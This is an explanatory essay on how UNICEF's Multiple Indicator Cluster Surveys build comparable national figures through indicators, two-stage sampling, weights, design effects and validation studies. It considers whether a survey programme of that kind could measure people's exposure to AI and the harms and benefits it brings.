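# Measuring AI's effects across countries: what UNICEF's household survey programme offers as a model

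## What MICS is, and what there is to measure about AI

The Multiple Indicator Cluster Surveys (MICS) are household surveys that UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, has supported since 1995. Countries carry them out, usually through their national statistical offices. Trained interviewers visit a sample of homes and ask residents a standard set of questions. The resulting figures on vaccination, schooling, clean water and many other topics can be compared across countries. Could surveys built the same way measure how artificial intelligence affects people?

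AI use is spreading across countries, but independent figures on it remain scarce. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* that most of what researchers know about AI use comes from companies' own logs. The best-known international series is Microsoft's, whose *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put AI users at 17.8% of the world's working-age population, up from 16.3% in the second half of 2025. The figure reached 18.8% in the second quarter, with 28.8% in the richer "Global North" and 16.2% in the "Global South", according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release.

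Microsoft estimated those percentages without interviewing anyone. In an earlier edition, Microsoft (2026) explained that it starts from telemetry, the usage data its own products send back, and then adjusts for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that some countries have too little data for this and get a regional average instead of their own estimate.

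Polls do reach people who are not any company's customers, but they have other problems. In September 2026, two large American polling organisations published results from 37 countries within five days of each other. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reported for the Pew Research Center that people were pessimistic about jobs and inequality. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reported for Gallup that optimism about AI outweighed concern. Both can be right, since a person may like AI in general and still fear for their job. But a reader's impression of whether the world is hopeful about AI would depend on which headline they saw first, and neither headline is about what AI has already done to people. Some polls are also sponsored by companies with an interest in the results. Ipsos interviewed roughly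 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google in autumn 2025, and it did so entirely online, which excluded people without internet access.

Gallup, in partnership with Microsoft, is now asking people about AI in more than 140 countries. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that it began because there was no standardized global data on how people think about the technology. There was a similar lack of data on children around 1990.

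### How MICS began

That year nearly 160 heads of state and senior officials committed to the goals of the World Summit for Children. The goals were highly numerical, covered areas such as immunization, nutrition and schooling, and were to be met by 2000. Governments also promised to monitor their progress, but most had no means of doing so.

*Monitoring the Situation of Children and Women for 20 Years* (Khan and Hancioglu, 2015), UNICEF's history of the programme, reproduces a 1995 review of the data that about 99 developing countries held. Four countries had figures on vitamin A supplements for children, and twelve had figures on the use of iodized salt. The average figure on stunting (children too short for their age) was 9.4 years old in sub-Saharan Africa and 12.5 years old in East Asia and the Pacific. These averages overstate the age of the figures that did exist, because the reviewers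 counted a country with no data since 1975 as 20 years out of date. Immunization figures, by contrast, were little more than a year old in nearly every region. Khan and Hancioglu attribute this partly to the World Health Organization (WHO), which already had a standard cluster survey for vaccination.

UNICEF's offices in South Asia had been adapting WHO's survey of vaccination and diarrhoea control. The India office added questions on vitamin A, respiratory infections and sanitation, and enlarged the sample. In 1993 the Bangladesh office began a similar survey, with a consultant from Dhaka University, to get figures for individual districts. UNICEF headquarters also approached the Demographic and Health Surveys, a larger household programme already operating in many countries, but that programme ran too few surveys a year.

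UNICEF therefore launched its own survey, MICS, in November 1994, with a directive from its executive director, James P. Grant, announcing "a standardized survey instrument for goal measurement". The instrument was divided into modules, each a self-contained set of questions on one topic. A country with good recent data on a topic could drop that module, or attach a module to a different survey. China's State Statistical Bureau carried out the first survey in February 1995, covering 60,027 households.

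The programme nearly lapsed after its first two rounds, which tracked the Summit goals. When those goals expired, UNICEF withdrew most of its support. Planning for a third round began only in 2003, after the UN declaration *A World Fit for Children* had asked UNICEF to keep reporting on progress. The Millennium Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2015, created further demand for the surveys, and by 2015 MICS supplied between 20% and 40% of the data on a range of indicators for those goals.

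UNICEF (2025) counts 118 countries that have carried out a MICS survey, and Hancioglu (2023), in *UNICEF's MICS7 Launch*, put the number of surveys at more than 350. The first round had 28 indicators, the sixth had 177, and the seventh, due to run until the end of 2026, has close to 200. Fieldwork also continues in hard conditions. For example, a Ukrainian research centre collected the data for the State Statistics Service of Ukraine's *Statistical Snapshots of key results from the MICS Survey in Ukraine 2025–2026* between October 2025 and March 2026.

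### What goes into a survey figure

The standard cheap treatment for a child with diarrhoea is oral rehydration salts dissolved in clean water. MICS reports the percentage of children under five with diarrhoea in the two weeks before the survey who received these salts. This percentage is an indicator, a statistic defined precisely enough that two teams working independently would count the same children. The two weeks are its reference period.

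The denominator is the group out of which a percentage is calculated. Suppose interviewers find 2,000 children under five, of whom 300 had diarrhoea in the past two weeks, and 120 of the 300 received salts. The indicator is 120 divided by 300, or 40%. Dividing by all 2,000 children would give 6%, from which we could learn almost nothing about how well parents and clinics treat diarrhoea.

A treatment figure from a clinic's own register would cost far less to produce, but it would leave out children whose parents stayed at home, who are probably the most likely to have gone without treatment. A probability sample avoids this gap by giving every child in the country a known chance of selection, greater than zero. Statisticians can then use the sample to estimate the figure for the whole population and calculate a margin of error.

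Company records of AI use, like a clinic's register, cover only the people who use the service. Parikh and colleagues compare them to a study of smoking that uses data only from people who buy cigarettes. Microsoft does report use as a share of the population aged 15 to 64, but it estimates that share by scaling up from activity on its own platforms, and the result depends on how well the adjustments work in places where few people use Microsoft products.

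Two sound percentages can still mislead when compared. They are comparable if a difference between them reflects a difference in the world and not in how people measured it. For example, the international definition of the goal for treating diarrhoea changed in 1993. The 1995 review found fairly recent data in every region under the old definition, but only 13 of the 99 countries had any data under the new one, which required extra fluids and continued feeding. A country that switched definitions could see its treatment rate rise or fall sharply even if children's care stayed the same.

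The way interviewers reach people also affects the results. In Nigeria, indicators of welfare and livelihoods differed by up to 63% between phone and in-person interviews, according to research the World Bank summarised on its Development Impact blog. A gap of that size could hide many real differences between countries.

Questions about AI already have this problem. The *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, collects the wording that various survey organisations use. Britain's statistics office asked about use of AI chatbots in the past month. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks about use of generative AI tools (those that produce text, images or other content on request) in the last three months, and the UN Development Programme asked about the past 12 months. Someone who tried ChatGPT once, six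 months ago, would count as a user in the UN Development Programme's survey but not in the other two.

In a model evaluation, testers give an AI system a set of tasks and score its outputs. Suppose paediatricians write 500 descriptions of children who need rehydration salts, and a chatbot recommends the salts in 475 of them. Its score is 95%, with test cases rather than households as the denominator. The score would be the same whether every parent in the country consulted the chatbot or none did, and it applies only to the version the paediatricians tested.

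### Exposure, harm, benefit and capability

"Measuring AI" can therefore mean several things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them. Four are worth keeping apart.

Exposure is contact with an AI system. Parikh and colleagues divide it into personal and ambient exposure, a distinction they borrow from research on air pollution. Personal exposure is direct, voluntary use, such as asking a chatbot about a rash. Ambient exposure happens to people whether or not they choose it. For example, an AI system may decide the insurance claim of someone who has never used ChatGPT. Interviewers can ask people about personal exposure. In a nationally representative American survey that Parikh and colleagues analyse, 57% of 1,163 adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose.

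Ambient exposure is much harder to measure in an interview, because people cannot report what they do not know about. Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) notes that workers, too, may use specialised software without knowing it contains AI, so a survey of workers can undercount it. The insurer knows how it handled the claim and the software maker knows what is in the software, but the household mostly knows neither.

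Harm is a change for the worse that an AI system causes in someone's life, such as a teenager becoming emotionally dependent on a companion chatbot. Benefit is a change for the better, as when a patient uses AI to understand medical terms and brings better questions to an appointment. The same person can experience both, perhaps from the same product. Parikh and colleagues suggest that moderate use might help people while extreme use hurts them, though nobody yet knows how the effects change with the amount of use.

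Unlike exposure, harm and benefit are claims about cause, which makes them harder to measure in a survey. An interviewer can record that a girl of 15 talks to a chatbot every day and that she is depressed, but those answers don't show whether the chatbot contributed. Parikh and colleagues sketch a study that would follow adolescents aged 13 to 17, none with an earlier diagnosis of depression, through 12 months of chatbot use and count new cases. Even with this design, cause would be hard to establish, because teenagers who are prone to depression may seek out chatbots and because the chatbot itself changes during the year. When they wrote, no nationally representative survey linked AI use to health outcomes.

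Capability is what an AI system can do under stated test conditions. Experiments that Parikh and colleagues cite found that language models can write false health information that readers cannot tell from a human's. This capability causes harm only if someone produces the text and other people come across it, believe it and act on it, perhaps by skipping a vaccination. Those steps depend on what people do, and the experiments did not measure them.

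AI does not need to be very capable to cause harm. Parikh and colleagues also cite a clinical algorithm, trained on historical cost data, that systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were. The algorithm could not hold a conversation, but it mattered because such algorithms help decide who receives care.

Exposure, harm and benefit are properties of people, so a household survey modelled on MICS could in principle provide some information about them. Strictly, exposure involves both a person and an AI system, but it is natural to count the people exposed. Capability is a property of the systems themselves, so a household survey cannot measure it. Model evaluations can measure capability, but not exposure, harm or benefit.

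### Existing proposals

The nearest official plan for internationally comparable measurement comes from ITU. A subgroup of its expert group on household statistics, led by Farah Paredes Viera according to ITU's record of the group's meeting, recommended a common definition of AI and five priorities for new indicators: use, awareness, frequency of use, domain of use (such as education) and specific activities (such as using a chatbot). The subgroup limited its questions on use to "conscious use", where people know they are dealing with AI, and acknowledged that this limits what the data can show. This mostly excludes ambient exposure. The five priorities also omit harm and benefit.

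The common definition is meant for people who design questionnaires, and the subgroup advised against using such technical language with respondents. Gallup's trials support that advice. Lau and Nugroho report that in interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, an abstract definition of AI confused participants more than it helped, and some South Africans used "ChatGPT" to mean any kind of AI. ITU's group has continued to work on the problem and produced a second report, *EGH subgroup on measuring the use of AI through household surveys*, in August 2026.

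Parikh and colleagues want population health studies to record AI exposure as routinely as they record diet or exercise, and they think existing international monitoring could add such questions at modest extra cost. Their proposal is broader than ITU's because it includes ambient exposure and health outcomes, but it is a research agenda and doesn't provide a questionnaire.

Neither proposal takes MICS as its model. Both would mainly add questions to existing surveys, but MICS is a programme with its own instruments, training and repeated rounds. Whether such a programme would suit AI is an open question. MICS began with numerical goals that governments had already signed, whereas ITU's five priorities came from discussions and a short questionnaire among the subgroup's members, and no government has a target to meet on any of them.

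## How MICS makes countries and years comparable

A MICS figure begins with a goal that governments have agreed on. Statisticians define an indicator of how close each country is to the goal, and UNICEF writes a module of questions to supply the indicator's numerator and denominator. Each country adapts the questions, interviewers put them to a sample of households, and analysts weight the answers and fill in a standard table. Finally, UNICEF checks the figure and adds it to a global database. A change of method at any of these steps can look like a real difference between countries or years, so the programme has rules for each step.

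### From a goal to a question

Most of the goals now come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. UNICEF is custodian or co-custodian of 19 of their indicators, so it is responsible for the definitions and for compiling countries' figures. MICS has a much longer list of indicators, and a question goes into a questionnaire only if the answer is used to produce one of them or a background variable. A background variable is a characteristic, such as household wealth or a mother's education, that analysts use to break an indicator down. UNICEF advises countries to apply the same rule to any questions they add.

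Even with this rule, the questionnaires grew from 107 questions in the first round to 740 in the fifth, by Khan and Hancioglu's count. This was partly because there were more indicators and partly because the average number of questions per indicator rose from 3.8 to 4.5. Hancioglu and Arnold (2013), in *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, estimated that completing all the questionnaires in one home took about two hours. Hancioglu worked on MICS and Arnold on the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), and they reported that technical staff on both programmes feared the interviews were getting long enough to reduce the quality of the answers.

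MICS adds a new indicator only if it has a clear definition, is relevant across the world, and measures something that policy can change. Once specialists have defined the indicator, they look at how other surveys have measured the same thing, draft questions and test them in the field, sometimes several times. The last test is a pilot inside a full MICS interview, because a module that works well alone may work badly in a long interview that covers many other topics.

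These pilots have changed the surveys. After the fourth-round pilot in Mombasa, Kenya, UNICEF added a dedicated measurer to field teams to weigh children and measure their height. The Mombasa team also concluded that a single adult should answer the whole household questionnaire. Until then, interviewers could choose different people for different modules, so two surveys might differ because one team had asked the grandmother about water and another her son.

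UNICEF has dropped good questions because they were impractical. The fifth-round pilot in Bogra, Bangladesh, included a short module on household consumption that performed well technically, but UNICEF left it out because it was difficult to adopt in practice. The fourth round offered a form on child disability only to countries that would follow the interview with a medical assessment of the child. Few did, so UNICEF withdrew the form.

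### What a country may change

Some MICS questions have blanks for local terms. The seventh-round form reproduced in IPUMS's *Care-seeking and Treatment of Diarrhoea* has a blank where the survey team inserts the local name for a packet of oral rehydration salts. IHSN, a network that catalogues household surveys, has one questionnaire in which the team filled the blank with "orosal, nelit", and another record with "rehydron, gastrolit". The local names keep the question's meaning the same, since few parents would recognise the phrase "oral rehydration salts".

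Countries also adapt the lists of possible answers, because health systems differ. If a mother says she took her child to a clinic, the list needs a code for that kind of clinic. Hancioglu and Arnold found that teams often got this wrong. For example, many teams left the generic wording in the line for the government's recommended homemade fluid, often because the country had no clear policy or recommended a long list of fluids. They also cite work on community health workers, who treat sick children in villages. If the list has no code for these workers, the survey cannot show whether a new programme that relies on them has reached more children.

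Besides changing the wording, a country may leave out modules, add its own questions, survey a single province or include extra households from a group it cares about, but it must preserve whatever gives the indicator its meaning. UNICEF's office in Punjab, Pakistan, told Khan and Hancioglu that the province adds indicators and adapts modules to local conditions, but keeps the style and format of the global questions and asks UNICEF's regional office and headquarters to agree to its plans. For example, if Punjab extended the two-week period in the diarrhoea question to a month, its results would no longer be comparable with those of other countries.

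Two surveys from the fourth round show how far apart countries can go within these limits.

| | Cuba 2010–2011 | Sierra Leone 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Extra households with children under five | Standard two-stage design |
| Household topics | Education, water and sanitation | The same, plus household characteristics, mosquito nets, child discipline and handwashing |
| Topics for women | Newborn health, contraception, HIV and others | The same, plus maternal health, female genital mutilation and attitudes to domestic violence |
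| Topics for children under five | Breastfeeding, care of illness, immunization | The same, plus birth registration, child development, malaria, height and weight |

Cuba has few births, so an ordinary sample of its households would have included too few young children to say much about them. Sierra Leone did not have this problem. Analysts can correct for the extra Cuban households by giving them less weight, but the missing modules limit the comparison. Both surveys asked about care of illness, including diarrhoea, but Cuba did not measure children's height, so there is no Cuban stunting figure to compare with Sierra Leone's. It therefore makes more sense to judge comparability for each indicator than for the surveys as a whole.

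In earlier rounds, UNICEF supplied a full set of standard questionnaires and countries mostly removed what they did not need. Hancioglu announced in 2023 that for the seventh round the programme would instead supply short base questionnaires, one each for households, women, men, children under five and children aged 5 to 17. These contain modules that apply everywhere, most of which provide data for Sustainable Development Goal indicators. Countries then add complementary topics according to their priorities and budgets.

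This should make the interview easier to tailor, and it protects a common core. However, figures on a complementary topic will exist only for countries that chose it. Those countries may well have already been worried about the problem or had a donor willing to pay, so an average across them would be a poor guide to the rest of the world. A module on AI would probably start out as a complementary topic.

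### Choosing the households

Even when countries ask identical questions, their results are hard to compare if one country surveys a fair sample and another surveys whichever households are easiest to reach. In the first round of MICS, countries could use a "random walk", in which interviewers picked a direction from a starting point and visited homes along the way. Interviewers could favour convenient homes, and nobody could calculate any household's chance of selection. UNICEF stopped recommending the method from the second round onward.

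Its replacement has two stages, as Nepal's latest survey illustrates. According to the National Statistics Office's *Nepal Multiple Indicator Cluster Survey 2024-25, Fourth round* (2026), statisticians began with a sampling frame, the list of areas into which the 2021 census had divided the country. They grouped these areas by province and by urban or rural location, then drew 540 in total, with each area's chance of selection proportional to its number of households. Over five months, 14 two-person teams visited all 540 areas and made a new list of the households in each. The office then drew 24 households from every list.

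The two stages fit together neatly. For a household in area *i*, within one such group of areas, the chance of selection is:

**(a × Mᵢ / M) × (b / Lᵢ)**

Here *a* is the number of areas drawn from the group, *Mᵢ* is the census count of households in area *i*, *M* is the census count for the whole group, *b* is the number of households drawn per area, and *Lᵢ* is the number of households on the fresh list for area *i*.

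In a group of 1,000,000 households, statisticians might draw 75 areas and then 24 households in each. An area with 200 households has a 1.5% chance of selection, and each household on its list has a 12% chance if the area is drawn, for an overall chance of 0.18%. An area with 100 households is half as likely to be drawn, but each of its households is twice as likely to be picked if it is, so the overall chance is again 0.18%. If the second area has grown to 150 households since the census, the overall chance for each falls to 0.12%. Analysts correct for this by counting each of those households one and a half times as heavily. Without the fresh list, they would not have known about the growth, and families in the new houses would have had no chance of selection.

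To include enough young children in Nepal's survey, the office aimed to select 12 households with a child under five and 12 without in each area. Where fewer than 12 households had a child under five, it took them all. This gave the two kinds of household different chances of selection, which the office calculated separately.

MICS recommends 15 to 30 households per cluster, the sampled group of neighbouring households in one area. Hancioglu and Arnold advise survey managers to choose the households in the central office, because teams in the field have an incentive to skip large families and remote homes. If nobody answers the door, interviewers must come back rather than substitute a neighbour, because people who are rarely at home differ from others. Even so, Nepal's teams completed questionnaires for 98% of the eligible children under five and 96% of the eligible men.

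Although MICS samples are called "national", Hancioglu and Arnold note that they cover only people in fixed households and exclude those in barracks, hospitals and hotels or on the street.

Most of the remaining fieldwork rules are meant to make interviewers work the same way. UNICEF recommends at least four weeks of training, and Nepal gave 30 days, including five days of practice and a two-day pilot. Nepal also trained 24 people to measure children and kept the 17 who performed best, one for each team. Interviewers entered answers on tablets, and teams sent the data to the capital daily when they could. This lets the central office run check tables while interviewers are still in the field and spot problems, such as an interviewer recording suspiciously few young children.

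### Weighting the answers

Analysts multiply each household's answers by a survey weight to correct for its chance of selection. The weight starts as the inverse of that chance, so a household with half the usual chance counts double. Analysts then raise the weights a little in places where more households did not respond. Finally, they scale the weights to add up to the number of interviews.

Nepal's household weights range from 0.077 to 7.5. The office sampled roughly equal numbers of households in each of the seven provinces, despite their very different populations, so that each province would have usable figures of its own. A household with the highest weight counts almost a hundred times as much as one with the lowest, so national figures calculated without the weights would be misleading.

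Analysts make one more adjustment for older children. To save time, interviewers ask about only one randomly chosen child aged 5 to 17 in each household. A child with three eligible siblings has a one-in-four chance of being chosen, so analysts multiply the household's weight by four. Any survey of teenagers' chatbot use that interviewed one child per household would need the same correction, or it would overrepresent children without siblings.

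### How many households are enough

Interviewing neighbours is cheap, but neighbours resemble one another, so the tenth interview in a village adds less information than the first. The design effect measures this loss. It is the variance of an estimate from the actual sample divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would have given. A design effect of 2 means that the survey is only as precise as a simple random sample half as large. For clusters of equal size, the usual approximation is:

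**deff = 1 + (m − 1)ρ**

In this formula, *m* is the number of people in each cluster who count towards the indicator, and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike they are. *ρ* is 0 if people in the same cluster are no more alike than people drawn from anywhere in the population, and 1 if everyone in a cluster is identical.

A question about drinking water applies to all 24 households in a cluster, and many of them share a pump. If ρ is 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 23 × 0.4, or 10.2. Nepal's design of 540 clusters provides for 12,960 households, but its estimate for this question would be only about as precise as one from 1,270 households picked at random. There might be just two children with diarrhoea in a cluster, and with a ρ of 0.1 the design effect would be 1.1, so clustering would reduce precision very little. This simple formula leaves out unequal weights, which raise the design effect further.

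UNICEF's manual for the third round is consistent with these invented cases. Its chapter *Designing and Selecting the Sample* says the design effect can be 10 or more for household characteristics but should be quite small for rare groups of people, and uses 1.5 as a cautious default for planning. It also explains why 600 clusters of 10 households give better estimates than 400 clusters of 15, although both total 6,000 households. However, teams have to travel to 200 more places under the first design.

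The chapter then gives a formula for the number of households a survey needs:

**n = [4 × r × (1 − r) × f × 1.1] / [(0.12r)² × p × h]**

The symbols are as follows:

- *n* is the number of households to select.
- *r* is the value that planners expect the indicator to have, such as 0.25 for 25%.
- *f* is the design effect.
- *p* is the share of the population that belongs to the indicator's target group, such as children aged one.
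- *h* is the average number of people in a household (the manual writes it as *nh*).
- 4 is the square of 2, because a 95% margin of error is about two standard errors.
- 1.1 adds 10% to make up for households that do not respond.
- 0.12*r* is the margin of error that planners will accept, set at 12% of the indicator's own value.

In the manual's example, planners expect a coverage rate of 25%, so they accept an error of 3 percentage points either way. With a design effect of 1.6, they need data on about 1,333 children. The target group makes up 3.5% of the population and households average six people, so there are 0.21 such children per household on average. Finding 1,333 of them therefore means visiting about 6,350 households. The planners expect 5% non-response, so they multiply by 1.05 instead of 1.1, which brings the total to 6,667.

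Another example in the same chapter is miscalculated. For an expected rate of 24%, a design effect of 1.4, a target group that makes up 3.5% of the population and households of four people, the manual gives a sample size of 10,303 households. The correct figure is about 9,680 with the usual 10% allowance for non-response, and lower with the 5% mentioned in the text. A country using the manual's figure would have paid to survey more households than it needed, though its data would not have suffered. Such errors show why a programme of this size should not rely on arithmetic by hand. UNICEF has since issued spreadsheet templates for calculating the sample size, choosing the households and working out the weights.

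A survey has only one sample but many indicators, and the formula gives a different sample size for each. In the third round, UNICEF advised planners to choose an important indicator that needs a large sample, usually one for a small age group, and accept that many others would be estimated more precisely than necessary. When choosing it, they were to ignore indicators with an expected value below 5%, which require impractically large samples.

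That advice matters for AI because a general household survey is much better suited to measuring common experiences than rare ones. Suppose a country wanted to know what share of its teenagers aged 13 to 17 talk to a companion chatbot every day. If these teenagers make up 10% of the population, households average five people, the design effect is 1.5, and planners expect 10% of the teenagers to be daily users, the formula gives 8,250 households. An ordinary MICS survey could cover that many. For a harm that 2% of teenagers had suffered, the survey would need about 45,000 households, though planners could lower that number by accepting a wider margin of error.

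### One indicator from question to national estimate

The indicator for treating diarrhoea with oral rehydration salts shows how the parts of the method work together. The interviewer asks the mother or caregiver of each child under five, "In the last two weeks, has (name) had diarrhoea?" The child counts in the denominator only if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, or the mother or caregiver does not know, the module ends.

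After questions about drinking, eating and seeking help, the interviewer reads out a list of treatments and asks whether the child received each one at any time since the diarrhoea began. The first is fluid made from a packet, which the interviewer calls by its local name, and the second is a ready-made rehydration liquid. A yes to either puts the child in the numerator. Zinc and homemade fluids are also on the list but are used for other indicators. The denominator includes all children who had diarrhoea, so a child whose mother cannot remember the packet counts in the denominator but not the numerator.

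The denominator can be much smaller than the sample. *Drank fluid made from special packet (ors) (Ca2a)* (Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics, 2010) describes the children's file from the country's 2007 survey, where only 1,745 of 17,093 records have a valid answer to the packet question. The wording also differs slightly from the current version. Interviewers asked whether the child had drunk the fluid, while the seventh-round form asks whether anyone gave it to the child. They also seem to have called it "ORS packet solution", the generic phrase that the local name should replace. Perhaps Nigerian mothers knew it as ORS, or perhaps nobody put in the local name.

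The imaginary survey, in which 120 of the 300 children with diarrhoea received salts, shows what the weights do. Half of the 300 live in a small province that planners oversampled, and 90 of those 150 received salts. The other 150 live in the rest of the country, and 30 of them received salts. Each child in the small province has a weight of 0.4, and each child elsewhere has a weight of 1.6.

The weighted numerator is 90 × 0.4 plus 30 × 1.6, which is 84. The weighted denominator is 150 × 0.4 plus 150 × 1.6, which is 300. So the national estimate is 28%. It is lower than the 40% from a simple count because the province with the good clinics has only a fifth of the country's sick children. With a design effect of 1.5, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so a neighbouring country with an estimate of 32% would not clearly be doing better.

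UNICEF supplies programs that do this calculation and produce the standard tables, and each national team adjusts them to match its questionnaire. The fifth round had 184 standard tables, up from 42 in the second. UNICEF's *Multiple Indicator Cluster Survey 2024-25* notes that the published report on Nepal's 2024–25 survey contains all the standard tables for its round. Specialists in UNICEF's regional offices and at headquarters review the work, from the sample design to the draft report, and countries send staff to workshops on design, data processing and interpretation. UNICEF made these arrangements because evaluations of earlier rounds had found that countries produced better data when it was more involved.

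### Why UNICEF recalculates published figures

Hancioglu and Arnold warn against copying the percentages from a country's successive reports and treating them as a trend, even with standard questions and tables. Indicators change as health policy changes and as survey designers learn what parents can reliably answer. The 1993 change to the diarrhoea definition was one of several since 1990.

Suppose a country's 2005 report gives 55% for children who received either rehydration salts or a recommended homemade fluid, and its 2015 report gives 40% for those who received salts. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so charting them together would wrongly suggest that care had collapsed. Because the 2005 interviewers recorded salts and homemade fluids separately, an analyst can go back to the original answers and count only the children who received salts. If that figure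 is 30%, treatment with salts has risen by ten percentage points.

UNICEF makes corrections of this kind before it adds figures to its global database. Its staff check the standard indicators for comparability and recalculate them if necessary, so a country's own report and the database can disagree without either being wrong. The database is the better source for trends, while the report shows what the country published at the time.

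The database also combines MICS with DHS, and the evidence that the two are comparable is more mixed than the MICS programme's own history suggests. Khan and Hancioglu write that a country can alternate between the two and build trends for most indicators with little concern about comparability. The definitions do match closely for rehydration salts. The DHS Program's *Oral Rehydration Therapy, Zinc, Continued Feeding and Other Treatments for Diarrhea* also specifies children under five, the past two weeks, and either packets or ready-made liquid. But Hancioglu and Arnold's comparison of the two programmes lists seven indicators, most of them about pregnancy and birth, for which the standard tables covered different periods or different children.

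DHS and MICS tables measured the share of births with a skilled attendant over different periods. DHS tables covered all births in the past five years, while MICS tables covered each woman's last birth in the past two. The midpoint of the DHS period is two and a half years before the survey, and the midpoint of the MICS period is one year before. If attendance were rising by four percentage points a year, the DHS figure would be roughly six points lower for the same country at the same time. An analyst can fix this by dropping the older births from the DHS file, but can't extend the MICS figure to five years if interviewers never asked about attendance at the earlier births.

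The two programmes also interview different people about children's treatment. DHS asks biological mothers, whereas MICS asks whoever looks after the child, so only MICS covers orphans and foster children. Hancioglu and Arnold examined 12 surveys to see whether this mattered. In three of them, underweight rates differed by more than five points between children living with their mothers and other children, but including the other children barely changed the national figures, presumably because there were few of them. They tested only nutrition, and acknowledged that results might differ for other indicators.

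Recalculation requires each person's original answers, because analysts cannot recover them from a published percentage. The old questionnaire must also have asked for enough detail. If the 2005 interviewers had asked about salts and homemade fluids in a single question, analysts could not separate the two later, and the trend for salts would have to start in 2015.

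## How accurate and timely MICS results have proved

Recalculating an old figure helps only if the original answers were right. MICS relies mostly on what mothers tell interviewers, and a mother may forget what happened, misunderstand the question or never have known the answer. To check how accurate such answers are, several research teams have put survey questions to people whose care someone else had observed or recorded.

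Two measures describe how good the answers are. Sensitivity is the percentage who say yes among people who really received the care. Specificity is the percentage who say no among people who did not. If *P* is the true share of people who received the care, a survey will report:

**P × sensitivity + (1 − P) × (1 − specificity)**

The first half of the formula covers people who correctly answer yes, and the second half covers people who answer yes by mistake.

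### What mothers in Mozambique remembered

In late 2011, nurses with checklists watched 525 births in 46 government hospitals and health centres in Mozambique. Stanton, Rawlins and colleagues (2013), in *Testing the Validity of Women's Self-Report*, compared the checklists with what 304 of the mothers told interviewers at home eight to ten months later. They fully accepted an indicator only if the average of its sensitivity and specificity exceeded 60%, where guessing would give 50%, and the percentage that a survey would report was within a quarter of the true one.

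Of the 27 indicators with enough cases to test, four met both requirements. Mothers could say whether they gave birth in a hospital or a health centre, whether staff encouraged them to have a companion, whether they had one, and whether someone placed the baby skin to skin on their chest. A question that MICS already used, about whether breastfeeding started within an hour of birth, did badly. The nurses saw 19% of babies start within the hour, but a survey based on the mothers' answers would have reported 76%.

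Rare events are especially easy to overstate. Staff gave an injection to speed up labour in 2.4% of births, or 24 in 1,000. With a sensitivity of 67%, about 16 of those 24 mothers would report the injection. But with a specificity of 77%, so would about 224 of the 976 mothers who had not had one. The survey estimate would be 24%, ten times the true rate. Some mothers may have been thinking of the injection staff give after the birth to prevent bleeding.

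Errors can also cancel out, so a survey can get the level right in one year and still miss almost all of a trend. Staff took the blood pressure of 59% of women in labour, and the survey figure would have been 58%, even though the individual answers were little better than guesses (sensitivity 63%, specificity 48%). If staff later checked 90% of women and mothers answered with the same accuracy, the survey figure would rise only to 62%.

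The indicator for skin-to-skin contact passed validation in Mozambique, but later studies in Mexico and Kenya found that a single question about it was inaccurate. *Perspectives and implications of the Improving Coverage Measurement Core Group’s validation studies* (Arnold and Khan, 2018) describes how the survey programmes responded to such findings. MICS tested the question in Belize with a photograph of the correct position and learned that staff had often wrapped the baby first. It now also asks about wrapping, so that analysts can leave wrapped babies out of the numerator.

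Arnold, who worked on the DHS, and Khan, who worked at UNICEF, also defend the surveys. They argue that the pass marks in these studies are somewhat arbitrary and that badly trained interviewers could explain some of the poor results. The argument about training is not very persuasive for Mozambique, where 11 of the 12 interviewers had worked on the country's 2011 DHS survey.

### Answers and health records in rural China

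Survey answers looked more accurate in Gongcheng, a rural county in southern China. In *A Validation Study Linking Population Survey Derived Coverage*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2013) interviewed 914 women about births in the previous five years and matched 908 births to health booklets or electronic records. The survey figure was between 0.8 and 1.5 times the figure from the records for 24 of 28 indicators.

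Part of this success came from how common the care was. According to the records, 99% of pregnant women had their blood pressure taken, and 98% of women reported this in the survey. The women without a recorded check also said they had had one, but they were too few to affect the total. The survey was much less accurate for less common care. Its estimate for Down's syndrome screening was 59%, against 18% in the records. Its estimate for measles vaccination was 70%, against 35%, partly because the researchers had left the minimum age for the vaccine out of their question.

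Embarrassment may also distort answers. Records showed that about 60% of women had been tested for HIV and a similar share for hepatitis B, but 54% reported the HIV test and 86% the hepatitis B test.

The records also had faults. They showed caesareans for 24% of births, while mothers reported them for 36%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the mothers may have been more reliable, since a caesarean is hard to forget.

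### Why a survey cannot diagnose pneumonia

MICS interviewers ask whether a child with a cough had fast or difficult breathing, and whether the problem was in the chest. *A Prospective Validation Study in Pakistan and Bangladesh* (Hazir, Begum and colleagues, 2013) tested how well the answers identify pneumonia. The study enrolled 950 children whom doctors had diagnosed with pneumonia and 980 who had only a cough or cold. Interviewers questioned the children's caregivers two or four weeks later.

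| Site | Sensitivity of MICS questions | Specificity of MICS questions |
|---|---|---|
| Islamabad, Pakistan | 66% | 67% |
| Dhaka, Bangladesh | 24% | 83% |
| Mirzapur, rural Bangladesh | 72% | 55% |

The same questions worked very differently in two parts of Bangladesh. Even if pneumonia were equally common in Dhaka and Mirzapur, the answers would make it look far more common in Mirzapur.

The rarity of pneumonia adds to the problem in a national survey. Campbell, el Arifeen and colleagues (2013), in *Challenges in Monitoring the Proportion of Young Children with Pneumonia Who Receive Antibiotic Treatment*, estimate that about 18 in 1,000 young children have it during a two-week period. If the questions had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, caregivers would report 14 real cases and 49 false ones per 1,000 children, so only 22% of the children in the denominator would have pneumonia.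 Two earlier community studies found much lower accuracy, with an average sensitivity of 31% and specificity of 91%.

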